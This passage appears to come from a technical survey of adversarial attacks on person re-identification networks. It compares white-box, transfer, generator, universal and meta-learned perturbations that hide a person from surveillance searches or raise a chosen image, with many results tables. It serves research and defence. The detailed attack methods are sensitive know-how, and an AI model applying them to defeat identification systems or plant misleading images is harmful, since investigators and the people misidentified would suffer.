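| 8 | 38.8% | 28.1% | 29.9% | 11.0% |
| 12 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 8.5% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 0.7% |

The feature attack does the most damage at budgets of 4 and above. At a budget of 8, it reduces rank-1 to 11.0%, compared with 28.1% for the best classification attack. The result is similar on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs where the network trained on 100 species and the searches used 100 others. There, at a budget of 8, the feature attack reduces rank-1 from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the best classification attack reduces it to 13.5%.

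If the feature attack's advantage comes from the mismatch between classes and searches, it should disappear where there is no mismatch. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with the same classes in training and testing. The feature attack did lose its advantage. At a budget of 8, it cut top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class comes first, from 93.1% to 1.8%, while the least-probable-class attack cut it to 0.13%.

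The feature attack reduced top-5 accuracy more, to 12.6%, compared with 29.0% for the best classification attack. The least-probable-class attack left top-5 accuracy at 57.2%, although it reduced top-1 accuracy almost to zero. An attack changes the predicted class if just one other class overtakes the correct one, which can stay in second place. The feature attack does not push the image towards any particular class, so it is slower to remove the correct one from first place. But when it turns $f$ towards $-f$, the class scores turn from $Wf$ towards $-Wf$ (where $W$ is the matrix of all the weight vectors, ignoring the constants, which are nearly equal here), and the class that had the highest score moves towards the bottom of the classifier's ranking of classes.

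The CIFAR-10 test is a suggestive but imperfect control. It uses a different network and much smaller images, and it removes two mismatches at once, because the classes are familiar from training and the score comes from the classification head instead of from distances. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage on Market-1501 comes from the unfamiliar people and how much from the switch to distances. Running searches for people in the training set, with the same Market-1501 network, would separate the two effects.

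The smallest budget, ε = 2, is an exception. There, the iterated attack on the most probable class was stronger than the feature attack on all three datasets, by 1.5 points of rank-1 on Market-1501 and by over 40 points of top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10. At this budget the attacks take only two or three steps, and the feature attack may waste the first one if its gradient at the clean image is close to zero. Attacks on rankings can still be strong at small budgets. With a budget of only 1, Kira and colleagues made two recent place-recognition models rank the right place first in at most 0.2% of searches, but their models and images are very different, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

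Later results for the opposite-direction attack conflict. The journal version, *U-Turn* (2023), reports in its abstract a consistently higher success rate than classification attacks on five retrieval datasets. But when Bouniot and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 5, mAP was 43.7% with Euclidean distance and 75.7% with cosine similarity, the latter barely below the clean 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues had reported 38.2% with cosine similarity at the smaller budget of 4. The two groups may have handled the scaling step differently. An attack that mainly shortens the feature vector would change Euclidean distances but hardly affect cosine similarity, which matches the pattern Bouniot and colleagues found.

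Working on feature vectors does not necessarily make an attack stronger, since the retested version did less damage by cosine similarity than the 2018 classification attacks did with a smaller budget. Because SMA is so much stronger than either version, the 2018 comparison probably understates the advantage of a well-built metric attack over a classification attack.

### Why classification attacks still do damage

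Classification attacks can still disrupt a ranking. In the table above, one with a budget of 16 cuts rank-1 from 88.6% to 4.9%, which would ruin most searches. Bouniot and colleagues write that such attacks are not usable in re-identification because the system ignores class information, but this is too strong if taken literally.

The classification head takes as input the same features that the system uses for ranking. Its weights are fixed during the attack, so a class score can change only if the feature vector changes. To lower the score of class $k$ by $\Delta$, the vector has to move by at least $\Delta/\lVert w_k\rVert$. A classification attack therefore always moves the query's feature vector, and a larger perturbation budget allows it to move the vector farther.

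The direction is still usually of some use. Training places people who look alike near each other, so a query and many of its true matches will tend to resemble the same training person and lie on the same side of the boundary. Pushing the query across the boundary then moves it away from those matches, as in the version of the plane example with the true match at (0, 1.5). It may also bring the query closer to matches on the other side, perhaps ones from a different camera angle. This would explain why classification attacks damage the average search considerably but still need a larger budget.

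The table suggests that a classification attack needs a budget about 50% larger than the feature attack to do similar damage. The feature attack leaves a rank-1 of 11.0% at a budget of 8, while the best classification attack needs a budget of 12 to reach 11.7%. The difference matters to an attacker who wants the change to stay invisible, and it is likely to be greater when the comparison is with stronger metric attacks such as SMA.

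Classification attacks also push true matches less far down the ranking than the feature attack does. At a budget of 16, an operator who looks at the first ten results would still find the person in 14.3% of searches after the best classification attack, compared with 2.9% after the feature attack. Judged by rank-1 accuracy alone, which is 4.9% and 0.7%, the system appears to fail almost completely under both attacks.

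All of these comparisons are white-box, and the advantage of metric attacks is less certain in other settings. In Ding and colleagues' test on ShuffleNet, the classification attack reduced mAP slightly more than the AP-based one. A perturbation that closely follows one network's feature space may lose some of its advantage on a network that arranges people differently. The mismatch between classification and ranking also affects defenders. Zhou and colleagues found that part of the robustness a network gains from training on adversarial images is in the classifier head, which a re-identification system discards.

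## Computing a perturbation when the model is known

An attacker who has the parameters of a re-identification network can compute how each pixel of an image affects the distances that decide the ranking. White-box attacks differ mainly in what other data the attacker needs, from none to a labeled collection of photos of many people. Almost all use the iterative method used against classifiers, but increase a different quantity $L$. In a metric attack, $L$ is a distance between the image's feature vector and a reference vector, which Bouniot and colleagues call a guide. A pushing guide represents the same person as the attacked image, and the attack increases the distance to it. A pulling guide represents somebody else, and the attack decreases the distance, so $L$ is the negative of that distance.

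For a pushing guide with feature vector $g$ and the squared Euclidean distance, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \lVert f(x)-g\rVert^2 = 2\,J(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)-g\big),$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the change in each feature per unit change in each pixel. The vector $f(x)-g$ points from the guide to the image, so each step moves the features away from the guide as far as a small change of the pixels allows. If the guide is the image's own feature vector, this gradient is zero at the clean image, as it is with cosine similarity.

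The attacker needs to know the distance measure as well as the network. Bai and colleagues also ranked Market-1501 with XQDA, a learned distance that weights the features and their combinations. The mAP on unperturbed images was 75.9% with XQDA and 77.5% with the Euclidean distance. Perturbations computed for one distance did less damage when the system ranked with the other, so an owner who secretly changes the distance measure gains some protection.

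### With only the image to be altered

The opposite-direction feature attack of Zheng and colleagues needs no second photo because its guide is the query's own feature vector with every sign reversed. In Bouniot and colleagues' terms, this is an artificial pulling guide. The attack starts from the unchanged query and moves each pixel value by 1 per step, for 10 steps at a budget of 8 and 20 steps at a budget of 16. It lowered the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 from 70.3% to 7.8% at a budget of 8 and to 0.7% at 16. The journal version of April 2023, *U-Turn*, extends the method to queries that the system processes at several image sizes.

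Bouniot and colleagues' Self Metric Attack (SMA) uses the image as its own pushing guide:

$$L(x^{(n)})=D\big(f(x^{(n)}),\,f(x)\big),\qquad x^{(0)}=x+\eta$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the image after $n$ steps. The random noise $\eta$, at most ε per pixel, prevents a zero gradient at the start. The clean feature vector $f(x)$ stays fixed, so every step moves the features farther from it.

The noise only partly determines the direction of the attack. It shifts the features by about $J\eta$, so the next gradient of the squared distance is about $2J^{\top}J\eta$. Repeated multiplication by $J^{\top}J$ favours the directions in pixel space along which the features change most. The attack therefore tends to find these directions, even though $L$ doesn't involve other people or the gallery.

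### With a second photo of the same person

An attacker who has another photo of the person can use it as the pushing guide. The two photos' feature vectors already differ, so the attack can start from the clean image. Bai and colleagues discard the training loss, take a query $p$ as the guide for a gallery image $x$ of the same person, and increase $\lVert f(x)-f(p)\rVert^2$.

On Market-1501 with a budget of 5, the iterated attack reduced the ResNet-50's mAP to 0.37% without momentum and 0.76% with it. Momentum slightly weakens the attack on the attacked model but helps against models the attacker can't inspect. Training with a triplet loss gave no protection, as the mAP of a ResNet-50 trained that way fell from 67.9% to 0.21%.

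Why should moving away from one photo also move an image away from the person's other photos? Bouniot and colleagues answer with the triangle inequality. Let $\hat{x}$ be the attacked image, $g$ the guide and $y$ another image of the same person, and let $D$ be the distance between their feature vectors. Then

$$D(\hat{x},y)\ \ge\ D(\hat{x},g)-D(y,g).$$

If $y$ is 0.3 from the guide and the attack moves $\hat{x}$ to 1.2 from the guide, $\hat{x}$ must be at least 0.9 from $y$. The attacker can therefore push true matches away without having seen them, if they are close to the guide.

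This guarantee weakens quickly when the images of a person are spread out. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the average distance between queries and true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these are plain Euclidean distances, the inequality guarantees only that another image 0.80 from the guide is at least 0.62 from the attacked image. Because 0.62 is less than 0.80, the inequality alone doesn't show that the attack moved the two images apart.

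It also doesn't account for impostors. Bouniot and colleagues acknowledge that the push may move the image into a region of the feature space that contains no other people, and the image then has to move farther before the ranking changes.

Some distance measures do not satisfy the triangle inequality, including the squared Euclidean distance that Bai and colleagues maximise. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the outer points. Cosine distance, $1-s$, fails too. For vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, it is 0.29 between neighbours but 1 between the outer pair. For vectors of length 1, the argument holds if we use $\sqrt{2-2s}$ instead, because this is the Euclidean distance, which satisfies the inequality.

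Experiments provide stronger support for pushing than the inequality does. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests, the guides came from the query set, so the attacker used none of the gallery images counted in the evaluation. Even with a single guide, the attack cut mAP from 76.0% to 3.2%.

The inequality gives a firmer result for a pulling guide, but only if the attacked image gets close to the guide. Suppose the guide is 1.3 from a true match and the attack brings the image to within 0.2 of the guide. The true match is then at least 1.1 from the attacked image, while any image within 0.4 of the guide is at most 0.6 from it and ranks higher. The images that close to the guide may be a handful showing one person, and then the true matches drop only a few places. Bouniot and colleagues point to an earlier pulling attack on image retrieval, by Tolias and colleagues, that lowered mAP only a little.

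### With a labeled collection of many people

Bouniot and colleagues' Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) is for an attacker with several photos of the person and labeled photos of many others. It averages the feature vectors of each person in the collection and selects the person whose average lies farthest from the attacked image. All photos of that person become pulling guides $h$, and all photos of the attacked person become pushing guides $g$:

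$$L(x)=\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{push}} D\big(f(x),g\big)-\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{pull}} D\big(f(x),h\big)$$

The attack starts from the clean image, without noise. In the tests it had about four guides of each kind.

Selecting the farthest person looks like a strange choice, since a similar-looking impostor would be easier to reach. The gradient helps to explain it. If $D$ is the squared distance and there are $k$ guides of each kind, the terms with $f(x)$ cancel and the gradient with respect to the features is

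$$2k\,(\bar{h}-\bar{g}),$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the averages of the two sets of guides. The image moves parallel to the line from its own person to the farthest one. As the ranking condition in the previous section implies, every impostor that lies farther along this direction than a true match gains on that match. That is probably most of the gallery, and it doesn't depend on the image ever arriving at the farthest person. With a nearby impostor as the target, far fewer people would lie in the right direction.

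Using only pushing guides gives a less useful direction, $2k\,(f(x)-\bar{g})$. It depends only on where the image lies relative to the person's other photos, not on impostors.

Bouniot and colleagues tested the two halves of FNA, pulling and pushing, separately on Market-1501, using Euclidean distance and a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. Pulling did more damage than pushing at budgets of about 5 and above, but less at smaller budgets, perhaps because a small budget doesn't move the image far enough towards anyone else. Combining the two did more damage than either alone at every budget. Pulling towards a randomly chosen person was always weaker than both pushing and pulling towards the farthest person, so pulling would probably do little for an attacker who has photos of only one or two other people.

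### Damage and computing time

The table shows Bouniot and colleagues' comparison on Market-1501, again for the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. All attacks altered the query in 15 steps of size 1, with a budget of 5.

| Attack | Other images needed | mAP, Euclidean distance | mAP, cosine similarity | Time for 3,368 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.02% | 77.53% | 80 s |
| Opposite-direction | none | 43.73% | 75.65% | 250 s |
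| Single-guide I-FGSM | one of the same person | 3.20% | 0.21% | 260 s |
| Self Metric Attack | none | 2.34% | 0.26% | 250 s |
| Furthest-Negative Attack | several of the same person and of others | 0.53% | 0.07% | 310 s |

Using a second photo to guide the attack adds surprisingly little. With Euclidean distance, SMA, which uses no other image, did more damage than the single-guide attack on both datasets, with both the cross-entropy and triplet models. With cosine similarity, the two attacks were equal on the triplet models, and the single-guide attack did slightly more damage on the cross-entropy models. A larger collection of photos helps more consistently, as FNA had the lowest mAP or tied for it in every row.

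For most purposes, though, an mAP of 2.34% is as useless to an operator as one of 0.53%. The stronger attack matters more when the budget is very small or the model has some resistance. Bouniot and colleagues found that the advantage of several pushing guides over SMA faded once the budget reached about 8.

With Euclidean distance, FNA lowers mAP to 0.53%, which is still above the 0.12% of a random order. With cosine similarity, or with the triplet-trained model, it lowers mAP to between 0.05% and 0.07%. This is close to the minimum of 0.04%, so the true matches sit near the end of the list.

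Computing time hardly restricts an attacker. Each query takes between 0.07 and 0.09 seconds on a single Titan X graphics card, and FNA takes about a quarter longer than SMA. The attacker also needs little skill, because Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch's published code, *adv reid* (2020), runs an attack with one command that specifies a trained model, a dataset, an attack and a budget.

These attacks remain the standard white-box test. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, whose 2025 defence was discussed earlier, report results for an undefended ResNet-50 at a budget of 8. Its mAP on Market-1501 falls from 78.5% to 1.25% under the single-guide attack, 0.27% under SMA and 0.20% under FNA. The small difference between SMA and FNA fits the earlier finding that extra guides matter less as the budget grows. The group's general formula for such attacks combines FNA's pushing and pulling guides with a perturbed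 starting image like SMA's.

### Why the opposite-direction attack fails with cosine similarity

In the table, the opposite-direction attack with cosine similarity leaves 75.65%, a loss of less than two points, while SMA with the same measure leaves only 0.26%. This gap is odd because, with cosine similarity, the two attacks have the same objective, budget and number of steps, so something else must account for it.

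The likely reason is that the opposite-direction attack starts from the clean image, where the gradient is zero and gives it no direction, whereas SMA's random noise does. This problem does not arise with Euclidean distance and unscaled vectors, because the guide is then $-f(x)$ and the gradient at the clean image is proportional to $f(x)$, so the attack can start by shortening the feature vector. As the vector gets shorter, gallery images with short vectors move up the Euclidean ranking, whoever they show. That would produce moderate damage, such as the drop to 43.73%.

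This explanation is an inference from the formulas, since Bouniot and colleagues don't discuss the figure. It assumes that their version of the attack used the same distance as the evaluation. It is also not quite complete, because rounding errors in practice often leave a tiny gradient instead of an exact zero. The sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step, after which the attack should start working. Zheng and colleagues' own version also started from the clean image, and it did far more damage with cosine similarity. The alternative from the previous section, that the retested version mostly shortened the feature vectors, is therefore still possible. Rerunning the attack with a little initial noise would be an easy way to decide between the two.

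### Altering the query or the gallery

The distance between two images is the same in both directions, so the formulas work equally well for perturbing a query or a gallery image. Perturbing a query changes its distance to every gallery image but affects only the searches that use that query. If the attacker perturbs a gallery image instead, only that image's position changes, but it changes in every search for as long as the image stays in the database.

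A person who wants to disappear from a gallery has to alter every image of themselves in it, because one image that the attack misses can be enough to keep a correct match at rank 1. If they can alter the query instead, a single perturbation pushes all the true matches down the ranking.

The strength of the attack depends little on whether the attacker alters the gallery or the queries. From the same clean score, Bai and colleagues' gallery attack reduced mAP to 0.37%, and Bouniot and colleagues' single-guide attack on queries reduced it to 0.21% with cosine similarity. The query attack took 15 steps instead of about six, which may explain the difference.

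Zheng and colleagues chose to attack queries because a database can hold millions of images and altering them all would take too long. At SMA's speed on the Titan X, a million images would take about 21 hours, so today computing time is a weak reason not to attack the database. A stronger reason is that the attacker would have to get altered images into someone else's database or intercept images on their way there.

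Another difficulty for gallery attacks is that a person who wants to hide in a database usually can't know which photo an investigator will search with. Bai and colleagues used the actual queries as guides. SMA would avoid this problem. Bouniot and colleagues tested it on queries, but nothing in the method prevents its use on gallery images.

### Hiding a person and bringing up a chosen one

To hide a person, an attacker can move the image in any direction that leads away from the true matches and towards some impostors. Bai and colleagues note that nobody can predict which images will then appear at the top. The attacker must move the image to one particular place to make a chosen person appear. Bai and colleagues' targeted attack does this by changing only the sign in the update.

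In one of their examples, the perturbations are too faint to see. Altering a true match lowered its similarity to the query from 0.829 to 0.105, and altering an impostor raised its similarity from 0.120 to 0.803. In another example, a search for a woman returned altered images of men in the top places. They illustrate the targeted attack with ranked lists like this one and give no success rate, so the examples show that it can work but not how often.

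In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) systematically measured how far chosen images moved in a ranking. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and product photos from eBay (Stanford Online Products), but no photos of people. In their candidate attack, the attacker alters one gallery image $c$ to raise or lower its position for a set of queries $Q$. In their query attack, the attacker alters the query to raise or lower a set of gallery images.

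A position in a list is a whole number that jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The candidate attack for raising an image replaces it with a sum over all queries $q$ and all gallery images $x$ in the gallery $X$:

$$L_{\text{CA+}}=\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;d(q,\tilde{c})-d(q,x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the altered image, and the attacker minimises the sum. A term is positive only while $x$ is closer to the query than $\tilde{c}$. The distances $d(q,x)$ don't change, so the gradient is

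$$\sum_{q\in Q} n_q\,\nabla d(q,\tilde{c}),$$

where $n_q$ is the number of gallery images still ahead of $\tilde{c}$ in the search for $q$. With a single query, $n_q$ only scales the gradient and has no effect on its sign, so the update is the same as in Bai and colleagues' targeted attack until the image reaches first place. With several queries, the attack puts more effort into the searches in which the image is still far down.

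A query attack is more complicated because the altered query changes every distance in the sum. To raise one gallery image, the attack has to bring the query closer to that image than to all the others. The table gives results on the product photos for a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 255. Positions are percentages of the list, with 0% at the top.

| Attack | Position before | After, one chosen query or image | After, ten chosen queries or images |
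|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a gallery image by altering it | 50% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Lower a gallery image by altering it | 1.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Raise gallery images by altering the query | 50% | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| Lower gallery images by altering the query | 0.5% | 54.9% | 21.9% |

Altering a gallery image moved it from the middle of the list to the very top for one query. For ten queries at once, it rose only to 2.6% of the way down the list, which in a gallery as large as Market-1501's would be around position 500, too low for an operator to notice. Lowering an image worked almost as well for ten queries as for one, probably because the queries were chosen differently. Those used to raise an image were random and so scattered over the feature space, and one image can't be close to all of them. An image was lowered for queries where it already ranked near the top. These lie close together,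 so a single change can move the image away from all of them.

If this carries over to people, hiding one image from everyone likely to find it is easier than making it appear in searches for many different people. That is plausible because the mathematics does not depend on what the images show, but these results can't replace a test on person images, since susceptibility varied a lot even among the three datasets. On the digits, a budget of 0.3, about 77 on the larger scale, still left the raised image at 2.1% for a single query.

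The query attacks in the table look weaker mostly because Zhou, Niu and colleagues also designed them to keep other results in place. An altered lamp query that suddenly returned shelves and toasters would arouse suspicion, so they added a term that keeps the five most relevant other images near the top. Giving this term more weight makes the attack harder to notice but weaker. On the digits with a budget of 0.3, an attack without the term moved a chosen image from 0.5% to 94.1% of the way down the ranking, about as far as the candidate attack did, but the five other images also fell to 89.4% on average. With a weight of 100, those five stayed at 1.6%, and the chosen image fell only to 8.6%.

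Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) strengthened this protection in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, an extended version that adds photos of birds and cars. They made the weight grow exponentially as the protected images fall in the ranking, up to a limit of one billion, because the attack tended to let those images drop in its later steps.

The same conflict would arise for someone who wants to remove one compromising photo from a search while keeping the rest of the list looking normal. Photos of the same person lie close together in the feature space, so altering the query to move it away from one tends to move it away from the others too. Altering the compromising photo itself avoids the conflict because the distances from the query to all the other images don't change.

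## Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

Operators of surveillance systems seldom publish their models' parameters, so an outside attacker usually cannot compute the gradients. A common alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes perturbations on a surrogate model and uses them against the target. Other attacks use the ranked lists that the target returns.

### What the surrogate and the target may not share

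Two image classifiers usually have the same classes and often the same training images, so a perturbation that makes one mistake a cat for a truck is likely to push the other towards "truck" as well. Two re-identification networks, by contrast, may have been trained on entirely different people. Their feature vectors can differ in length, and the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other. The attacker can therefore carry over only the changed pixels, not a guide or a direction in feature space.

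Suppose a small perturbation $\delta$ moves the surrogate's features by $J_s\delta$ and the target's by $J_t\delta$, with $J$ defined as before for each network. The attacker chooses $\delta$ so that $J_s\delta$ moves the surrogate's features away from those of the true matches. But the target's ranking depends on $J_t\delta$, in a feature space the attacker has never measured. The attack transfers to the extent that both networks respond to the same pixel patterns.

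Bian and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the attacker's preparations can differ from the real search. In a cross-model attack, the target has a different architecture from the surrogate. In a cross-dataset attack, the target was trained on and searches a dataset that the attacker did not use to prepare. In a cross-test attack, the target searches photos from a dataset other than its own training set, as happens when an operator buys a finished system and installs it in a new building. All three can occur together. Research on classifiers mostly considers only cross-model attacks.

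### One surrogate or several

Bai and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its images are simply reused against other models. They altered Market-1501 images to attack a surrogate model, a ResNet-50, and cut its mAP to 0.37%. The same images reduced the mAP of three other baseline models from between 67.9% and 79.1% to between 24.1% and 29.4%. Each of these models lost roughly two thirds of its score, while the surrogate lost nearly all of it. The conditions favoured the attacker, because all the models had the same training set and the attacker knew the queries.

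One of the three targets was another ResNet-50, trained with the triplet loss instead of cross-entropy. It lost 64% of its mAP, while ResNeXt-50, a different architecture trained with cross-entropy, lost 68%. Knowing the target's architecture therefore helped the attacker little without knowing how the owner trained the model.

Momentum lowered the three scores further, to between 21.4% and 25.5%, presumably because it smooths out parts of the gradient that depend on details of the surrogate. Without momentum, extra steps can make the attack transfer less well. With the triplet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate on DukeMTMC-reID, a single FGSM step lowered the other three baseline models' scores more than the iterated attack did.

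An attacker with several surrogates can average the distances they produce:

$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m(x)-f_m(g)\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the guide image and $M$ is the number of surrogates. The average works even if the networks' feature vectors differ in length, because each distance is a single number. If each gradient is the sum of a part common to all the networks and a part specific to that network, the specific parts partly cancel when the gradients are added. With three surrogates, the common part triples, while specific parts that are unrelated and equal in size grow only by a factor of about 1.7.

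Bai and colleagues attacked three of their four baseline models in this way and tested the result on the fourth. When the cross-entropy ResNet-50 was left out, its mAP fell to 14.6%, compared with 22.3% when the attack used the best single surrogate. The other three models, each left out in turn, ended between 16.5% and 21.2%. But the attack became weaker on the surrogates, whose combined ranking kept an mAP of about 4%.

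### Training a generator

Iterated attacks start from scratch with every image. The attacker can instead train a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any photo in a single pass. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) presented a generator trained on a small set of photos without identity labels. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed a generator specifically to disturb the ranking.

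Their mis-ranking loss is the triplet loss with the roles exchanged. For an attacked image $\hat{x}$, let $n$ be the farthest image of anybody else in the training batch and $p$ the nearest image of the same person:

$$L_{\text{mis}}=\max\big(0,\;\lVert f(\hat{x})-f(n)\rVert^2-\lVert f(\hat{x})-f(p)\rVert^2+\Delta\big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the farthest impostor is closer than the nearest true match by at least the margin $\Delta$. At that point every impostor in the batch ranks above every true match, which is the worst possible list.

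Wang and colleagues combine this with three other losses. A misclassification loss attacks the classifier head. Another loss trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell attacked photos from real ones, and trains the generator to make attacked photos that the discriminator classifies as real. A perception loss compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and attacked photos at several scales, so that large pixel changes remain inconspicuous.

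The table shows results on Market-1501 with a budget of 16. The attacker has full access to the target, AlignedReID, a part-based model with a rank-1 accuracy of 91.8% on clean images.

| Objective | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional misclassification (least probable identity) | 28.5% | 23.8% |
| Modified misclassification (spread over all wrong identities) | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Mis-ranking | 4.5% | 5.1% |
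| Modified misclassification and mis-ranking | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Mis-ranking does much more damage than either classification objective, and adding a classification loss to it increases the damage further. Wang and colleagues found that the conventional loss conflicts with the perception loss, so the first row probably understates how effective the conventional loss is.

The attack weakens sharply as its budget shrinks. Rank-1 is 0.1% at a budget of 20, 1.4% at 16 and 24.4% at 10. The Self Metric Attack cut the mAP of a ResNet-50 to 2.3% with a budget of 5. The targets differ, but a generator that has to work on any photo will probably always be weaker than an attack computed for one photo. Replacing the discriminator with a standard one also weakens the attack, raising rank-1 at a budget of 10 from 24.4% to 53.3%.

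Wang and colleagues also limit how many pixels the attack changes. A yes-or-no choice of pixels has no gradient, so they give each pixel a probability based on the discriminator's output, with random noise added. The forward pass keeps only the $k$ most probable pixels, and the backward pass uses the probabilities, which have gradients.

The attack is weaker when it changes fewer pixels. Rank-1 accuracy is 39.3% when it changes half of them and 72.7% when it changes a quarter. Raising the perturbation budget compensates for this, reducing rank-1 to 0.6% with an eighth of the pixels and 8.2% with a sixteenth. Wang and colleagues put the minimum at one thirty-second of the pixels, but rank-1 is still 59.4% at that level.

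The selected pixels lie mostly on the upper body. This choice of location probably doesn't contribute much. With a budget of 40, moving random noise from random pixels to the selected ones lowered rank-1 accuracy from 81.9% to 79.4% for Gaussian noise and from 51.1% to 50.7% for uniform noise.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues trained the generator on Market-1501 and attacked AlignedReID models trained on other datasets. Rank-1 accuracy under attack was 4.9% on CUHK03, 17.7% on DukeMTMC-reID and 35.1% on MSMT17. Only the CUHK03 result fits their description of the attack as almost as good as a white-box one, and that model's rank-1 accuracy was just 61.5% before the attack. Attacks on other architectures on Market-1501 reduced rank-1 accuracy to between 14.8% and 31.7%.

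Bian and colleagues later retested the method with a budget of 8. Its mAP drop rate was 73.1% in the cross-model setting and 43.8% when the dataset changed as well.

### One perturbation for every photo

Ding and colleagues train a universal perturbation on 800 photos. It takes no computation at the time of the attack, and the attacker need not know in advance who will appear. Their approximation of average precision (AP) makes the attack list-wise, meaning that the objective depends on the whole ranked list instead of on pairs or triplets.

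True AP, like a position in the list, has no useful gradient. Distances between vectors of length 1 lie between 0 and 2, so Ding and colleagues place evenly spaced marks on this range, an interval $\Delta$ apart. A gallery image at distance $d_i$ adds to mark $k$ the weight

$$\delta_i(k)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|d_i-(k-1)\Delta|}{\Delta}\Big).$$

With marks 0.1 apart, an image at distance 0.53 adds a weight of 0.7 to the mark at 0.5 and 0.3 to the mark at 0.6. If its distance grows slightly, a little weight moves to the later mark, which gives the attacker a gradient. The precision at a mark is the true matches' share of all the weight up to that mark, and the approximate AP averages these precisions over the true matches.

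Ding and colleagues add a second term that penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the attacked photo and does not involve any network. This makes the perturbation smoother, and a faint human silhouette then appears in the middle of it.

The table shows drop rates averaged over five networks trained on DukeMTMC-reID and tested with a budget of 10. For the last column, the attacker prepared the perturbation on MSMT17.

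| Objective | Same network | Other networks | Other networks and other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 83.7% | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| Approximate AP | 98.5% | 47.3% | 31.8% |
| Approximate AP and smoothness | 94.5% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

The list-wise objective is clearly better than the classification objective on the network used to prepare the attack, but its advantage shrinks on other networks and nearly disappears when the dataset changes too. The smoothness term weakens the attack by four points on the same network but strengthens it by 33 points on other networks and by 50 when the dataset also differs. Smoothing the perturbation therefore mattered more for transfer than the choice between a ranking and a classification objective. This is probably because networks differ most in how they respond to fine, pixel-level patterns, which the smoothness term suppresses.

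The attack also works on video, where the attacker adds the same pattern to every frame. On the MARS video dataset, the average drop rate across networks was 61%.

These results depend a lot on the budget. In a separate cross-model test with a budget of 6, the smoothness term raised the drop rate from 13.5% to 47.0%, far below the figures in the table. Bian and colleagues retested with a budget of 8 and found a drop rate of 69.4% in the cross-model setting and 48.1% when the dataset differed too. Their perturbation may also have been weaker because they prepared it on DukeMTMC-reID, which is smaller than MSMT17.

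### Training on simulated transfer

A generator trained against one surrogate learns to exploit that surrogate. Meta-learning instead trains the generator to succeed on an unfamiliar model or dataset. Subramanyam (2023), in *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification*, trained a generator on Market-1501 and used MSMT17 as the unfamiliar dataset. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, the attack cut the rank-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on DukeMTMC-reID from 78.3% to 7.5%. Without meta-learning, rank-1 accuracy fell to 24.9%. The comparison does not separate the effect of meta-learning from that of the extra dataset.

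Subramanyam also trained generators without identity labels, treating an altered copy of a photo as a second photo of the same person. With unlabeled photos from MSMT17, the attack reduced a model's rank-1 on Market-1501 from 94.2% to 47.6%. With labels, rank-1 fell to 33.1%. An attacker who can only collect anonymous pedestrian photos can therefore still do harm, though less than one who has labels.

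Bian and colleagues, whose journal version dates from 2025, simulate changes of model and dataset together. They use three surrogates, all trained on DukeMTMC-reID, and photos from DukeMTMC-reID, CUHK03 and MSMT17. Each simulated task goes through the following steps:

1. Pick one surrogate and one dataset, and compute the loss $L_{\text{tr}}$, which rewards moving the features away from those of the clean photo.
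2. Make a trial update of the generator's parameters, $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{tr}}(\theta)$.
3. Pick a different surrogate and dataset, and compute the loss $L_{\text{te}}(\theta')$ there.

After five such tasks, the real update changes $\theta$ to lower the average of the second losses. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{te}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{te}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{te}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{tr}}(\theta).$$

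The last term favors parameters for which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a change that improves the attack on one model and dataset also improves it on another.

Random erasing, one of two additions used only in the third step, divides the perturbation into a coarse grid and, with a probability of 0.8, deletes a fifth of the cells, so the generator cannot rely on damaging only the region that one surrogate uses most, such as a bag.

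The other addition imitates models trained elsewhere. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean $\mu$ from each feature and divide by a stored spread $\sigma$. Both numbers come from the training images. Bian and colleagues mix the surrogate's own values with those it would have on another dataset:

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\mu_{\text{te}}+(1-\lambda)\mu_{\text{tr}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\sigma_{\text{te}}+(1-\lambda)\sigma_{\text{tr}}$$

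Because $\lambda$ is random, the generator meets many slightly different feature spaces without the cost of training new surrogates.

The table gives average results with a budget of 8. "Familiar" architectures are those of the three surrogates, and the rest are those of eight other models.

| Setting | Attacked queries | Target's architecture and training set | mAP before | mAP after | Drop rate |
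|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | DukeMTMC-reID | new, DukeMTMC-reID | 65.0% | 7.7% | 88.2% |
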